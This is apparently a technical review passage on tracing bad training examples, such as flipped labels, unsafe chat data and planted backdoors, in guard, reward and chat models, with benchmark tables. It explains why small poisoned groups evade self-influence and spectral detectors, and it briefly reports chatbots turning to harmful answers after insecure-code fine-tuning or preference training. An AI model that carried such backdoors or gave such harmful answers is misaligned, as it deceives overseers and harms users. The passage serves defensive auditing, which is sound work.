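Min and colleagues compared influence scores with asking a language model which answer in each pair is better. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, giving each three worked examples. Because each model gave one verdict per pair instead of a ranking, they compared its recall with that of the influence scores at the same false-positive rate. The influence scores beat GPT-4o by 5.3% and Gemini by 25.6% for length, and by 14.8% and 11.9% for flattery. Giving Gemini up to 50 worked examples did not help.

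The comparison somewhat favours attribution. The researchers asked the judges to pick the more helpful and honest answer, with only worked examples as a hint of the fault. Attribution used reference sets of hundreds or thousands of pairs that the researchers had picked with that fault in mind. Both judges are 2024 models, far weaker than today's, so attribution's narrow win over GPT-4o on length might not hold if the test were repeated with current models.

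The two approaches detect different things, because attribution can also flag a pair with a defensible label, such as one where the longer answer was better.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so Min and colleagues also trained reward models on the original labels. They took the 100 pairs that raised the loss on the reference set the most and 100 random pairs, shuffled the answers and hid the labels. Four people chose the more helpful and honest answer in each pair or declared a tie.

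| Pairs reviewed | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flattery, top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Flattery, random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The top of the length ranking contained 3.6 times as many wrong labels as a random sample, and the top of the flattery ranking contained 1.7 times as many. Both differences are too large to be due to chance. In the length experiment, the preferred answers in the top 100 often contained factual errors, so the wrong labels were not all a matter of taste. Two of the four annotators co-wrote the paper, but they could not see the original labels.

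The random samples also show how much error rates can vary within one data set. The annotators disagreed with 13 of 100 random labels in the length data, but with 33 of 100 in the flattery data, which came from a newer part of HH-RLHF. With samples of this size, the true rate for the length data could plausibly be from 7% to 21%.

These errors affect the AUC results too. Min and colleagues counted every label they had not flipped as correct, although many were already wrong, so a method's AUC fell when it rightly ranked one of those wrong labels highly. For instance, only one of the four pairs that did most to cause flattery was a planted flip, but all four had labels that favoured agreeing with the user. The true AUC may therefore be higher than 0.711.

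### Finding out what a labeller got wrong

Attribution can also help an auditor work out what mistake the bad labels share. Min and colleagues simulated a labeller who judged answers on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weighted these qualities wrongly. Every version of the labeller rewarded verbosity, for example, while a simulated expert slightly penalised it. The labeller supplied 8,218 training pairs and the expert 432 reference pairs.

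The researchers trained a reward model on the labeller's pairs and scored those pairs against the expert's. They split the pairs at the median score and fitted a linear rule that used the four qualities to separate the helpful half from the harmful half. This rule replaced the labeller's old weights. Averaged over five sets of wrong weights, the labeller's agreement with the expert started at about 73% and rose by 15.8%. Two methods based on distances between activations lowered agreement.

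Real labellers may disagree about whether an answer is correct, not just about how much correctness matters. An auditor can still use the idea by comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring examples to see how they differ.

### How much depends on the reference set

Small reference sets were enough for Min and colleagues. In repeated trials, the AUC stopped improving at about 50 reference pairs for length and about 100 for flattery. An expert could label that many in a day or two.

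The content of the reference pairs mattered far more. When the researchers replaced the reference pairs for length with ones whose preferred answers were long, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, almost exactly 1 minus the original value. This suggests that the scores mostly reflected whether a training pair favoured long answers and depended little on whether its label was right. An auditor who had suspected the wrong fault would have put most of the flipped labels near the bottom of the list.

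The reference pairs also have to resemble the training data. Min and colleagues tried 145 pairs with short preferred answers from HelpSteer2, a data set of real users' prompts and a newer chatbot's answers. The AUC for length fell from 0.800 to 0.620, about the same as the 0.616 from the reward model's own confidence, which needs no reference set. A developer who tests a classifier on a public benchmark and uses the failures as a reference set could have the same problem. Failures from the classifier's own traffic are safer if its training data resembles that traffic.

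### Unsafe examples in chatbot data

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison of methods on safety data. They started with 10,000 harmless conversations and added 97, 66 or 70 unsafe examples, depending on which of three public sets they used. The unsafe share was therefore always below 1%, which is much closer to the running example's 0.1% than the share in Min and colleagues' experiments was. They fine-tuned three chatbots on the mixtures, then ranked the training examples against 10 or 30 separate unsafe examples.

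Jiao and colleagues repeated the test after adding between 66 and 121 harmful requests paired with refusals. Developers often train chatbots on such examples, and an auditor should leave them alone. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to average precision, for Llama-3.2-1B. A random order would score about 0.01. The first two rows show guard models that only read each example, so their results don't depend on the chatbot.

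| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.550 | 0.302 |

The refusals barely affected WildGuard and Llama Guard, but every attribution method lost between a quarter and almost half of its score. Jiao and colleagues looked at the top 100 examples for each method and found many refusals ranked among the unsafe examples. A refusal shares its subject and much of its wording with an unsafe answer to the same request, and the scores reflected this. Subtracting each example's similarity to refusals, as He and colleagues do, might help, but Jiao and colleagues did not test it.

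An easy test can be misleading. On one of the three sets, all five gradient methods in the table ranked the unsafe examples from JailbreakBench perfectly on Llama-3.2-1B when the refusals were left out. Adding the refusals lowered their scores to between 0.37 and 0.60. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the examples had been easy to find because of their regular structure.

The refusals also lowered scores on a larger chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing internal representations scored 0.989 without the refusals and 0.585 with them, while LESS fell from 0.627 to 0.372. Comparing representations isn't strictly an attribution method, because it doesn't estimate an example's effect on the model, but it scored higher on average than all the gradient methods for that chatbot.

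A developer who wants to remove plainly unsafe text from a chatbot's data should therefore start with a good content classifier. The choice of classifier matters, because OpenAI's moderation service scored only 0.269 without the refusals and a version of Nvidia's Aegis guard model scored 0.332. WildGuard may have had an advantage on one of the three sets, which its developers created, but it scored 0.989 on JailbreakBench, which came from a different team.

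Jiao and colleagues also found that LESS can fail when the unsafe reference answers come from the chatbot itself. In one test, they replaced the unsafe answers in the reference set with ones the chatbot had produced, and the score for LESS on one of the three sets fell from 0.724 to 0.006, no better than a random order. The chatbot's answers apparently added too much noise to the gradients. Such noise should matter less for a guard model that gives a one-word verdict, because the verdict contains no extra text.

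### Removing the noise from ordinary words

Most words in an unsafe answer are ordinary. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2026) points out that neutral tokens, such as the filler words and harmless facts that any fluent text needs, make it harder to match unsafe training examples with unsafe reference examples. The paper's method reduces these tokens' contribution to the representations of both the training examples and the reference set. It works with both hidden states and gradients.

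In tests on jailbreaks and gender bias, denoising significantly improved the attribution methods. An early version from February 2025 outperformed the best existing methods by up to 7.5% on jailbreak data, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. When a chatbot's answer mixed safe and unsafe content, that version first used moderation classifiers to pick a small set of unsafe examples to trace, so it depended partly on the content classifiers that attribution is supposed to improve on.

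### RepT's near-perfect results

RepT, which compares internal representations and their gradients, did far better than other methods in its developers' own tests. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three chatbots of 7 or 8 billion parameters on a mix of 250 harmful examples and 4,750 ordinary ones, then traced individual harmful answers back to the training data. Depending on the chatbot, 97% to 99% of the 250 highest-ranked training examples were harmful.

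LESS was accurate only at the very top of its list. At least 90% of its first ten examples were harmful, but only 24% to 29% of its first 250 were. An auditor could use such a list to find a few leads, but not to delete every harmful example. The standard influence function did worse than chance in its first ten places. Li and colleagues blame answer length, since short answers have larger gradients and can dominate the ranking. Guard models' verdicts are all about equally short, so length should cause much less error there.

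In a second test, the researchers added a trigger to 250 of 5,000 ordinary instructions and changed the tone of the answers. RepT found almost all of them, while LESS did little better than a random order. In a third test, they added 100 examples with factual errors, such as the wrong chemical symbol for silver, to 900 sound ones. RepT was again the most accurate method, and 88% to 98% of the first 100 examples it ranked contained the error. The influence function did somewhat better on this smaller data set, where 60% to 98% of its first ten examples contained the error.

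These results don't show that RepT can separate unsafe examples from safe ones that resemble them. Li and colleagues didn't include refusals of harmful requests in their tests, and Jiao and colleagues found that comparing representations gave nearly perfect scores until they added such refusals. In the backdoor test, every failure that the researchers traced contained the trigger, so an auditor who noticed the repeated text could have found the poisoned examples with an ordinary text search.

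The two sets of results also conflict. DataInf scored between 0.02 and 0.14 for harmful data in Li and colleagues' tests but more than 0.55 in Jiao and colleagues' tests without refusals, even though unsafe examples were much rarer in Jiao and colleagues' data. The two studies used different data and chatbots, and Jiao and colleagues averaged the scores over a reference set instead of tracing one failure at a time. Whatever the explanation, a method's score on one benchmark is a poor guide to its score on another data set.

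### Causes that look nothing like the failure

Content classifiers have little to detect when the training examples look harmless. For example, chatbots fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could link these answers to the insecure code. They collected answers from two fine-tuned chatbots and kept only the clearly harmful ones. They then used SimpleLoRIF to score 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code against these answers.

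The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model, which is a strong connection, but 0.604 for a Qwen model, which is only a little better than guessing. The harmful answers contained no code, so a shared subject cannot explain the result. Reddy and colleagues used a balanced data set, where even a random selection has 50% precision. If only 0.1% of the examples had been insecure, a list based on the Qwen scores would probably have been almost useless.

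Reddy and colleagues also applied gradient similarity to Tulu 3, a public collection of fine-tuning examples, with 43,469 unsafe answers as the reference set. Nobody had planted examples in Tulu 3, so the results could not be checked against known answers. The highest-scoring fifth of the data included an unusual number of Python error messages, arithmetic word problems and simple requests for a Python function. A language model that rated each example for safety flagged between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three mathematics collections. Gradient similarity flagged 7.9%, 19.4% and 17.2% of them, so its scores depended on something that the safety ratings did not capture. The researchers describe the patterns as suggestive and do not claim that arithmetic word problems make a chatbot unsafe.

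Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied another failure that nobody had planted. During preference training, the open chatbot OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. The researchers used probes to identify the training examples responsible, and removing those examples before retraining reduced the behaviour. The training method, DPO, uses preference pairs like those for a reward model but trains the chatbot on them directly. This makes the study closer to a reward-model audit than the other chatbot studies are, although it traced a chatbot's answers rather than a classifier's scores.

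### The missing test on guard models

None of these studies traces a guard model's mistakes to its own training data. Jiao and colleagues used WildGuard and Llama Guard in their comparison, but only to examine a chatbot's data.

A method that compares only the requests can't separate the corrupted examples in a guard model's data from the many correctly labelled examples that look just like them. In the running example, the 32 harmful requests labelled "harmless" could sit among hundreds of similar requests labelled "harmful".

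When a guard model chooses between two verdicts, its labels should help gradient methods. The label "harmful" pushes the score for a request one way and "harmless" pushes it the other way, so two similar requests with opposite labels should get attribution scores with opposite signs. In a chatbot's data, a refusal and an unsafe answer differ less neatly because each is a long text with many words unrelated to safety. Attribution may therefore work better on guard models than the results with refusals suggest, but this is a prediction from the formula, and nobody has measured it in these studies.

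A content classifier would be less useful than it was for chatbot data, because every guard model's training set contains thousands of harmful requests that belong there, and the classifier would flag them all. The developer would have to compare its output with the existing labels, which amounts to relabelling the data set and would also turn up all the accidental labelling errors.

A developer could run the missing test by adapting Min and colleagues' procedure. The developer would flip the labels on 32 harmful requests of one kind in a copy of the data, train a guard model on that copy and collect the requests the model missed. They could then score the training examples against those requests and count how many of the 32 ranked in the top few hundred. That count would be more informative than an AUC because it measures the part of the ranking that a person would read.

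## Why attribution becomes less reliable at scale

Researchers have mostly tested attribution on data sets of 1,000 to 15,000 examples. A real audit can be harder because there are more examples to search, the model is larger or trains for longer, or many examples contribute to one failure. More computing power solves only some of these problems.

### More examples to search

Suppose the scores of sound examples follow a bell curve and a corrupted example scores three standard deviations above their average. About 0.135% of sound examples would score higher than the corrupted one by chance. That is one or two examples in a data set of 1,000, 45 in the running example's 33,000, and about 1,270 in the 939,343 that Reddy and colleagues ranked. The method is equally accurate in all three cases, but the auditor has to read many more examples in the larger data sets to reach the corrupted one.

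The Controlled Attribution Benchmark of Yu and colleagues includes a test of how scale affects attribution. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on invented facts, each stated in ten documents. They then asked about a fact and measured each method's recall, the share of those ten documents that it ranked in the top ten. As the number of facts rose from 25 to 50 to 100, TRAK's recall fell from 0.32 to 0.24 to 0.16. Yu and colleagues conclude that the number of facts matters much less than the other properties they varied. That is true of most methods they tested, but EK-FAC's recall rose from 0.62 to 0.67, then fell to 0.22.

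### Larger models and longer training

The effect of model size on attribution is hard to isolate, because studies of larger models also change the data, the learning rate and the length of training. There is better evidence on how the training run itself affects attribution.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined methods that follow the training run step by step, as TracIn does. They left one example out of one training step, finished the run, and compared the change in the final model's loss with the method's estimate. They distinguished three sources of error: the formula may not match the way the developer trained the model, the linear approximation may be poor, and computers round numbers and do not always repeat a calculation exactly. The rounding errors were small.

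The worst mismatch was in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model. Most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, where each change is proportional to the current gradient. Developers of language models nearly always use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. It also keeps running averages of past gradients, so a training example continues to affect later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared it with the one for plain gradient descent. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

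| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The remaining error came mostly from the linear approximation. It grew with the learning rate, because larger steps take the model further from the point where the approximation holds. It also grew with the number of training steps left, because each step adds some error and carries forward the error from earlier steps. On small image classifiers, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect near the end of training and much worse near the beginning.

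The paper's guidelines are for choosing training data, and only some of them suit an audit. One that does is to match the formula to the optimiser, so the developer's record of training settings has to include the optimiser. The paper also recommends looking only a few steps ahead and adjusting the number of steps to the learning rate. On handwritten digits, the best number was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 at 0.0001. But an auditor wants to explain the finished classifier, so looking a few steps ahead is enough only for the last part of the training run. A lower learning rate would also help, but developers choose the rate to get a good classifier.

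Deng and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. The estimates had a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error, but the team tested the method only on small digit-recognition networks.

MAGIC has no optimiser mismatch because it differentiates through the actual training run, but it can still break down on a long run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then used MAGIC to trace the ability to solve problems that combine addition and multiplication. The run for their 86-million-parameter model had 30,518 steps. As the software worked backwards, the quantity it was tracking grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, that compounds to a factor of more than 10^52, which exceeds the limit of about 10^38 in the usual 32-bit number format.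 Almost 45% of the scores came out infinite or undefined.

Capping the growth made the scores finite but not useful. Their agreement with retraining was 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, and with only 12 retrained models in each, neither figure is distinguishable from chance. Over stretches of 100 steps, on a 152-million-parameter model, agreement was between 0.86 and 0.99. A dot product of gradients from a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the same test.

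A guard model's training run falls between those lengths. One pass over 33,000 examples takes about 1,030 steps with 32 examples per step, or 65 steps with 512. Lee and colleagues saw agreement vanish at 400 steps on the smaller model, but they also changed the number of examples per step, so length may not be the only reason. Fine-tuning is probably easier to trace than training from scratch, because the model changes less. A developer who uses MAGIC on a guard model should still check some of its predictions against retrained models before relying on them.

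### Why the effects of a group do not add up

If a model predicts the average of ten labels, eight of them 1 and two wrongly 0, it predicts 0.8. The influence function estimates that removing one of the zeros would raise the prediction by 0.8/10, or 0.08, so the estimates for the two zeros add up to 0.16. But removing both raises the prediction to 1, an increase of 0.20. The estimate is too low because it divides by ten when only eight labels remain.

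With m zeros among n labels, the estimates add up to m(n − m)/n², while the true rise is m/n. The estimated total is therefore the true rise multiplied by (n − m)/n, the share of labels that remain after removing the zeros. If 32 of 33,000 labels were wrong, the estimate would be about 0.1% too low, which is negligible.

The ridge example shows that an estimate can be far too low even when the group is a tiny part of the data set, because the group can still account for most of what the model has learned about one feature. Only the penalty λ and the k corrupted examples determine how the model treats the rare feature, so the estimate captures λ/(λ + k) of the true effect. With λ = 10 and k = 32, that is 10/42, or 24%, which is why the estimates added up to 0.36 when the true change was 1.52.

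The combined effect of a group of examples can also differ from the sum of their individual effects, because examples change one another's influence. In homeopathic learning, for instance, clean data strengthens a backdoor that the bad examples barely produce on their own.

Chen and colleagues measured how well exact MAGIC scores predict the effect of removing larger groups. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between predictions and retraining results was 0.91 when they removed a random 1% of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5%. For a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, it was above 0.99 for both percentages. These figures probably understate the problem for an audit. A random 5% is spread over every kind of example, while corrupted examples may all concern the same thing. Rank correlation is also unaffected by an error that makes every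 estimate too small by the same proportion.

In the arithmetic experiment, worked examples were more than twice as common as expected among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of text blocks. Their helpful and harmful scores largely cancelled out, leaving an average close to zero. Yet when Lee and colleagues left worked examples out of the next stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they left out the same amount of random text. Part of this gap arose because the test problems used the same format as the worked examples. An auditor who averages attribution scores by supplier could clear the supplier whose data matters most.

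### Many documents for one fact

The main experiment in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark tests whether spreading responsibility for an output across more documents also makes the ranking of those documents less accurate. The model learned 50 invented functions, each of which returns a constant. Between 1 and 50 documents described each function, in styles from tutorials to test files. The test question used wording that appeared in none of them. Recall is the share of a function's N documents that a method ranked in its top N, and a random ranking would score 0.02.

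| Documents per function | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Times the model read each document | 200 | 40 | 20 | 7 | 4 |

TRAK at its published size fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Much of TRAK's drop comes from compression, since the version that keeps more of each gradient still found half of the documents. The last row is a reason for caution about the others, because Yu and colleagues kept the length of training roughly constant, so the model read each document far less often when there were more of them. Less repetition may account for some of the fall.

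They then added one look-alike for each document, a single line that had the same form as the test question and gave the same answer, but for a different function. TRAK's recall fell to zero however many documents there were, and EK-FAC's average recall fell from 0.59 to 0.06.

Plain word matching did far better. BM25, a search-engine formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, found every document when the look-alikes were left out and 96% on average when they were included. It ran in seconds on an ordinary processor. The test suits BM25 because the name of an invented function appears in the question and in every document about that function.

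Two changes to the scoring restored most of the lost recall. The first uses the loss −log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps the gradient from shrinking when the model is confident. The second scores a document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them, because the evidence for a fact is in a few words and the rest add noise. In one test with look-alikes and 50 documents per function, the dot product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Recall rose to 0.30 with only the top tokens scored, 0.35 with only the loss changed, and 1.00 with both changes. Across the whole benchmark, the two changes raised the recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

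With both changes, EK-FAC found all the documents at every group size. This matches the ridge example, where the error does not change the ranking. But in a second task, where the model learned rules such as sending suitcases with a red strap to one of two queues, EK-FAC's recall after both changes fell from 0.87 with 5 documents per rule to 0.41 with 50. No other gradient method averaged more than 0.35 on this task.

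### Is tracing a fact like finding a wrong label?

The benchmark resembles an audit because many examples teach the same thing and others only look similar. The second task is closer than the first to a guard model's task, because the answer is always one of two words and depends on one property of the input. The repaired methods also did worst on this second task.

Some of the benchmark's difficulties should not arise with a guard model. A document about a function has some 240 tokens, most of them irrelevant, but when a guard model is trained to output a one-word verdict, only that word counts toward the loss, so top-token scoring has little to fix. The look-alikes also benefited from being short, because the standard scores divide by a document's length, which favours a line of 12 tokens. When Yu and colleagues used sums instead of averages, EK-FAC's recall with the original loss rose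 from 0.06 to 0.44. Changing the loss is the fix that should also help with a guard model, since the model can be just as confident about a corrupted label it has learned.

The labels also make word matching more useful. An auditor can search for the words of a missed request, discard every result labelled "harmful", and read the rest. If the 32 corrupted items in the running example share distinctive words with the ten missed requests, this search could find many of those items in seconds. It would not find a cause that doesn't resemble the failure, such as the insecure code that made chatbots give harmful advice. It is also less helpful for preference pairs, which have no such label to filter by.

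### Do influence functions fail on language models?

To test the attribution method MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the examples from the fine-tuning data of Gemma-2B, Google's small open model, and retrained it each time. MAGIC's predictions of the resulting loss had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual loss, while the best earlier methods did no better than guessing. On an image classifier, the correlations were 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the earlier methods.

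That comparison is a fair test of prediction, but it uses methods that estimate an average over many runs to predict one particular run, which can differ greatly from the average. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). Patterns by type of text did recur across runs, such as the prominence of worked examples at both extremes of the rankings.

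To explain why the deployed classifier fails, an auditor needs the effect in that classifier's own training run. The average effect across training runs matters more for predicting whether a newly trained classifier will be free of the failure, and MAGIC can provide that average only by repeating the calculation for several runs.

A method can also be bad at predicting the effect of random removals and still find the corrupted examples. Removing a random 1% of the training data produces many small effects that mostly cancel out, while 32 similar corrupted examples all change the model in the same direction. Min and colleagues got useful rankings of flipped labels from DataInf, one of the older approximations. In a test by Yu and colleagues on a language model with 300 million parameters, removing the examples chosen by EK-FAC made a clear difference. For each method, they removed the 11,522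 of 1.56 million training examples it ranked as most responsible for 50 facts, then retrained the model with eight seeds.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 30 |
| EK-FAC with the new loss | 44 |
| TRAK | 8 |
| TRAK with the new loss | 40 |
| BM25 | 15 |
| Every example marked as stating one of the facts | 9 |

The bottom two rows show how benchmarks can mislead when they count a method as right for finding the documents that state a fact. BM25 found 76% of those documents, far more than the other methods did, but removing the examples it chose did less damage than removing the ones EK-FAC chose. The model apparently relied on other examples as well. Similarly, an auditor who finds wrong labels about the right subject hasn't yet shown that they caused the failure.

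Older attribution methods do not reliably predict how much a classifier will change if its training data changes, but they can still often produce a list of training examples worth reviewing.

### Cost or accuracy

Min and colleagues timed two ways of scoring 100,000 preference pairs against 1,000 reference pairs. DataInf took 28.8 hours. Their own version took 11.1 hours to compress the gradients and then 92 seconds to compute the scores. DataInf has to calculate every gradient at least twice because uncompressed gradients are too large to store.

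Reddy and colleagues were much faster, processing 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips. Most of the saving came from using only the last four blocks of the network, which cut the time by 92%.

The times in these papers rise roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so we can scale them to the 33,000 in the running example. The results are rough because the models, chips and text lengths differ between papers. The figure for MAGIC assumes that training the classifier takes an hour.

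| Method | Estimated time for 33,000 examples |
|---|---|
| BM25 | Under a minute |
| SimpleLoRIF | 2 minutes on eight H100s |
| DataInf with compressed gradients | 3.7 hours, then 30 seconds for each new reference set |
| DataInf | 9.5 hours for each reference set |
| TRAK | 18 hours on one A100 |
| EK-FAC | 11 days on one A100, or 32 hours on eight |
| MAGIC | 3 to 5 hours for each group of failures |

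The EK-FAC figure is somewhat high because it comes from jobs in which Yu and colleagues also ran two other methods, tried both losses, and scored every token separately for 200 questions.

MAGIC takes a lot of compute only when an auditor wants separate scores for many failures. Chen and colleagues propose two shortcuts, MAGE to recover the scores themselves and SPELL to predict the results of retraining. For 500 test inputs, SPELL's agreement with retraining was 0.34 for the image classifier and 0.39 for the language model with 50 runs, and 0.45 and 0.55 with 100 runs. The full 500 runs gave 0.91 and above 0.99. Because cutting most of the runs loses most of the accuracy, an auditor with ten missed requests of one kind would do better to combine the requests and run MAGIC once.

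For a classifier with tens of thousands of training examples, attribution is limited by accuracy rather than cost. A company that can afford to train a guard model can afford the computation in any row of the table, and paying people to read a few thousand examples could easily cost more than computing the scores. Cost still matters for a developer who has millions of examples, or who updates the classifier every week and audits each version.

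An auditor with spare computing power can gain some accuracy by using less compression, which made a large difference to TRAK, and by repeating MAGIC over several training runs. The auditor can also use it to try more than one explanation of the failure, because a new reference set takes only half a minute once the software has stored the gradients.

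## Searching for bad examples when no failure is known

Attribution starts from a known failure, such as the ten missed requests in the running example. A backdoor often leaves the developer with no failure to trace, because tests without the trigger don't reveal it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) point out in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors for this reason.

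Existing test results can reveal some failures that the overall error rate hides, so an auditor should first sort those results by subject. This would have exposed the failure in the developer's test. The ten missed requests barely changed the overall false-negative rate, but they were the only ten of their kind, and a model that misses 5% of requests at random would miss all ten about once in ten trillion tries.

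It would not expose a backdoor. Suppose from here on that the 32 corrupted examples share a trigger, and that the guard model still catches requests of the same kind when they lack the trigger. The auditor can look for examples that stand out in the training data, or for inputs that change the trained model's verdict.

### Self-influence

Self-influence is a training example's effect on its own loss. If removing an example would make the model much worse at predicting that example's label, the rest of the data did not teach the label. This is often true of mislabelled examples, and Garima and colleagues proposed self-influence as a way to find them. The auditor needs no reference set:

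1. Compute the gradient g of each training example's loss.
2. Multiply it by the inverse curvature, H⁻¹, or leave the curvature out, as TracIn does.
3. Multiply the result by g again, which gives gᵀH⁻¹g, and read the examples with the highest scores first.

The scores fall when bad examples come in groups. In the ridge example, each of the k corrupted examples has a gradient of size 4λ/(λ + k), and the curvature is 2(λ + k), so the self-influence is

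8λ²/(λ + k)³

With λ at 10, a single corrupted example scores 0.60. When there are 32 similar corrupted examples, each scores only 0.011, about 56 times less, because the model can learn the same thing from the other 31. Isolated honest mistakes would therefore probably fill the top of a list ranked by this score.

Real networks behave similarly. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in 1% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small pictures, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The more planted pictures a model had trained on, the more firmly it gave the planted label to planted pictures it had not seen. When they planted the backdoor in 5% of the data, each model saw so many planted pictures that a few more or fewer made no difference. Removing one would have had almost no effect, so its self-influence would have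 been close to zero.

Checkpoints from before the model learned the trigger can help, as they do with TracIn. But honest mistakes also have high loss at that stage, and the running example may contain thousands of them.

### Clusters and spectral signatures

Another approach is to look for a group of examples that the model handles differently from the rest. Tran and colleagues' spectral method does this with the model's internal representations:

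1. Train the classifier on all the data, including any bad examples.
2. For each label, record the representation of every example at one of the later layers, and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples and train again.

The method relies on the classifier having learned the trigger. When a trigger decides the label, the classifier represents it strongly, which separates the examples that contain it from the others. Tran and colleagues could not separate the two groups using the raw images.

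The auditor has to guess the largest plausible number of bad examples, and the method removes one and a half times that number from each label. It therefore removes examples even when the data is clean.

In tests on CIFAR-10, 250 corrupted pictures among the about 5,000 with one label were enough to create a backdoor. The method often removed every corrupted picture, and after retraining, the trigger worked barely more often than on a clean model. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same steps to models that read program code.

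A few dozen bad examples are much harder to find this way. Suppose the representations of sound examples have a standard deviation of σ in their most variable direction. A group that makes up a share ε of the label, with its average a distance Δ from that of the sound examples, adds this much variance along the line between the two averages:

ε(1 − ε)Δ²

The line is sure to be the most variable direction only if its added variance exceeds σ². With 5% bad examples, Δ has to exceed about 4.6σ. If half of the running example's data is labeled "harmless", the 32 corrupted examples are 0.19% of those 16,500, and Δ has to exceed 23σ. The guarantee that Tran and colleagues prove requires an even larger separation. The squared distance must be at least 6σ²/ε, which means a distance of at least 11σ in the first case and 56σ in the second.

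Activation clustering, another method from 2018, has the same weakness. It splits each label's representations into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect. The usual algorithm looks for the split that leaves the least spread within the clusters. Cutting a large bell-shaped cloud down the middle reduces the spread more than separating a tiny group, unless that group is very far away. The 32 corrupted examples would have to be about 18σ away.

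An auditor is more likely to find the corrupted examples by searching each subject separately. If the data covers 100 subjects equally, about 165 examples in each carry the label "harmless". The 32 corrupted examples would be 19% of those, and the spectral method could find them at a distance of 2.5σ. This only works if the corrupted examples all fall under one subject.

The auditor can use gradients, each divided by its length, instead of representations. Gradients depend on the label, which should help separate wrongly labelled requests from similar ones with correct labels, but the arithmetic about small groups stays the same.

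Khaddaj and colleagues compared several defences on CIFAR-10 with 1.5% to 10% of the pictures altered. The altered pictures had wrong labels in half of the experiments and correct labels in the rest. The table shows how often the retrained model recognised pictures containing the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was about 86% without any defence, so a figure near 86% means the defence worked.

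| Defence | Wrong labels (four experiments) | Correct labels (four experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11–50% | 42–76% |
| Activation clustering | 11–49% | 51–83% |
| Spectral method | 13–78% | 72–86% |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 85–86% | 71–86% |
| Khaddaj and colleagues' method | 83–85% | 84–85% |

Khaddaj and colleagues, who used their own version of the code, got much worse results from the spectral method than its developers did. When the bad examples had wrong labels, the method did worse with 5% bad examples than with 1.5%, so a larger share doesn't guarantee that it will find them.

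The method in the last row searches for the group of examples that most strengthen one another's effect on the model. It was the most consistent, but it used 100,000 training runs for each experiment and usually deleted 10% of the data. If each run took an hour, a developer with one machine would need more than 11 years for one experiment.

### Words with too much influence

Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, look for suspicious words instead of suspicious examples. The auditor first names the label that an attacker would want. For a guard model that is easy, since the worrying label is nearly always "harmless". The method then has four steps:

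1. Train a small temporary classifier on a balanced part of the data.
2. In each example with the suspect label, delete one word at a time and record how far the classifier's score for that label falls.
3. Average the results for each word over all the examples that contain it, ignoring words that appear too rarely.
4. Flag the words with the highest averages, delete the suspect-label examples that contain them, and train the final model on the rest.

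The team tested SCOUT mainly on small text classifiers, with 5%, 8% or 10% of the data poisoned. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked when an input contained the trigger. Each range covers several classifiers and data sets.

| Type of trigger | Without SCOUT | With SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 91–100% | 3–24% |
| Fixed sentence | 89–100% | 0–27% |
| Word that suits the subject | 69–100% | 25–44% |
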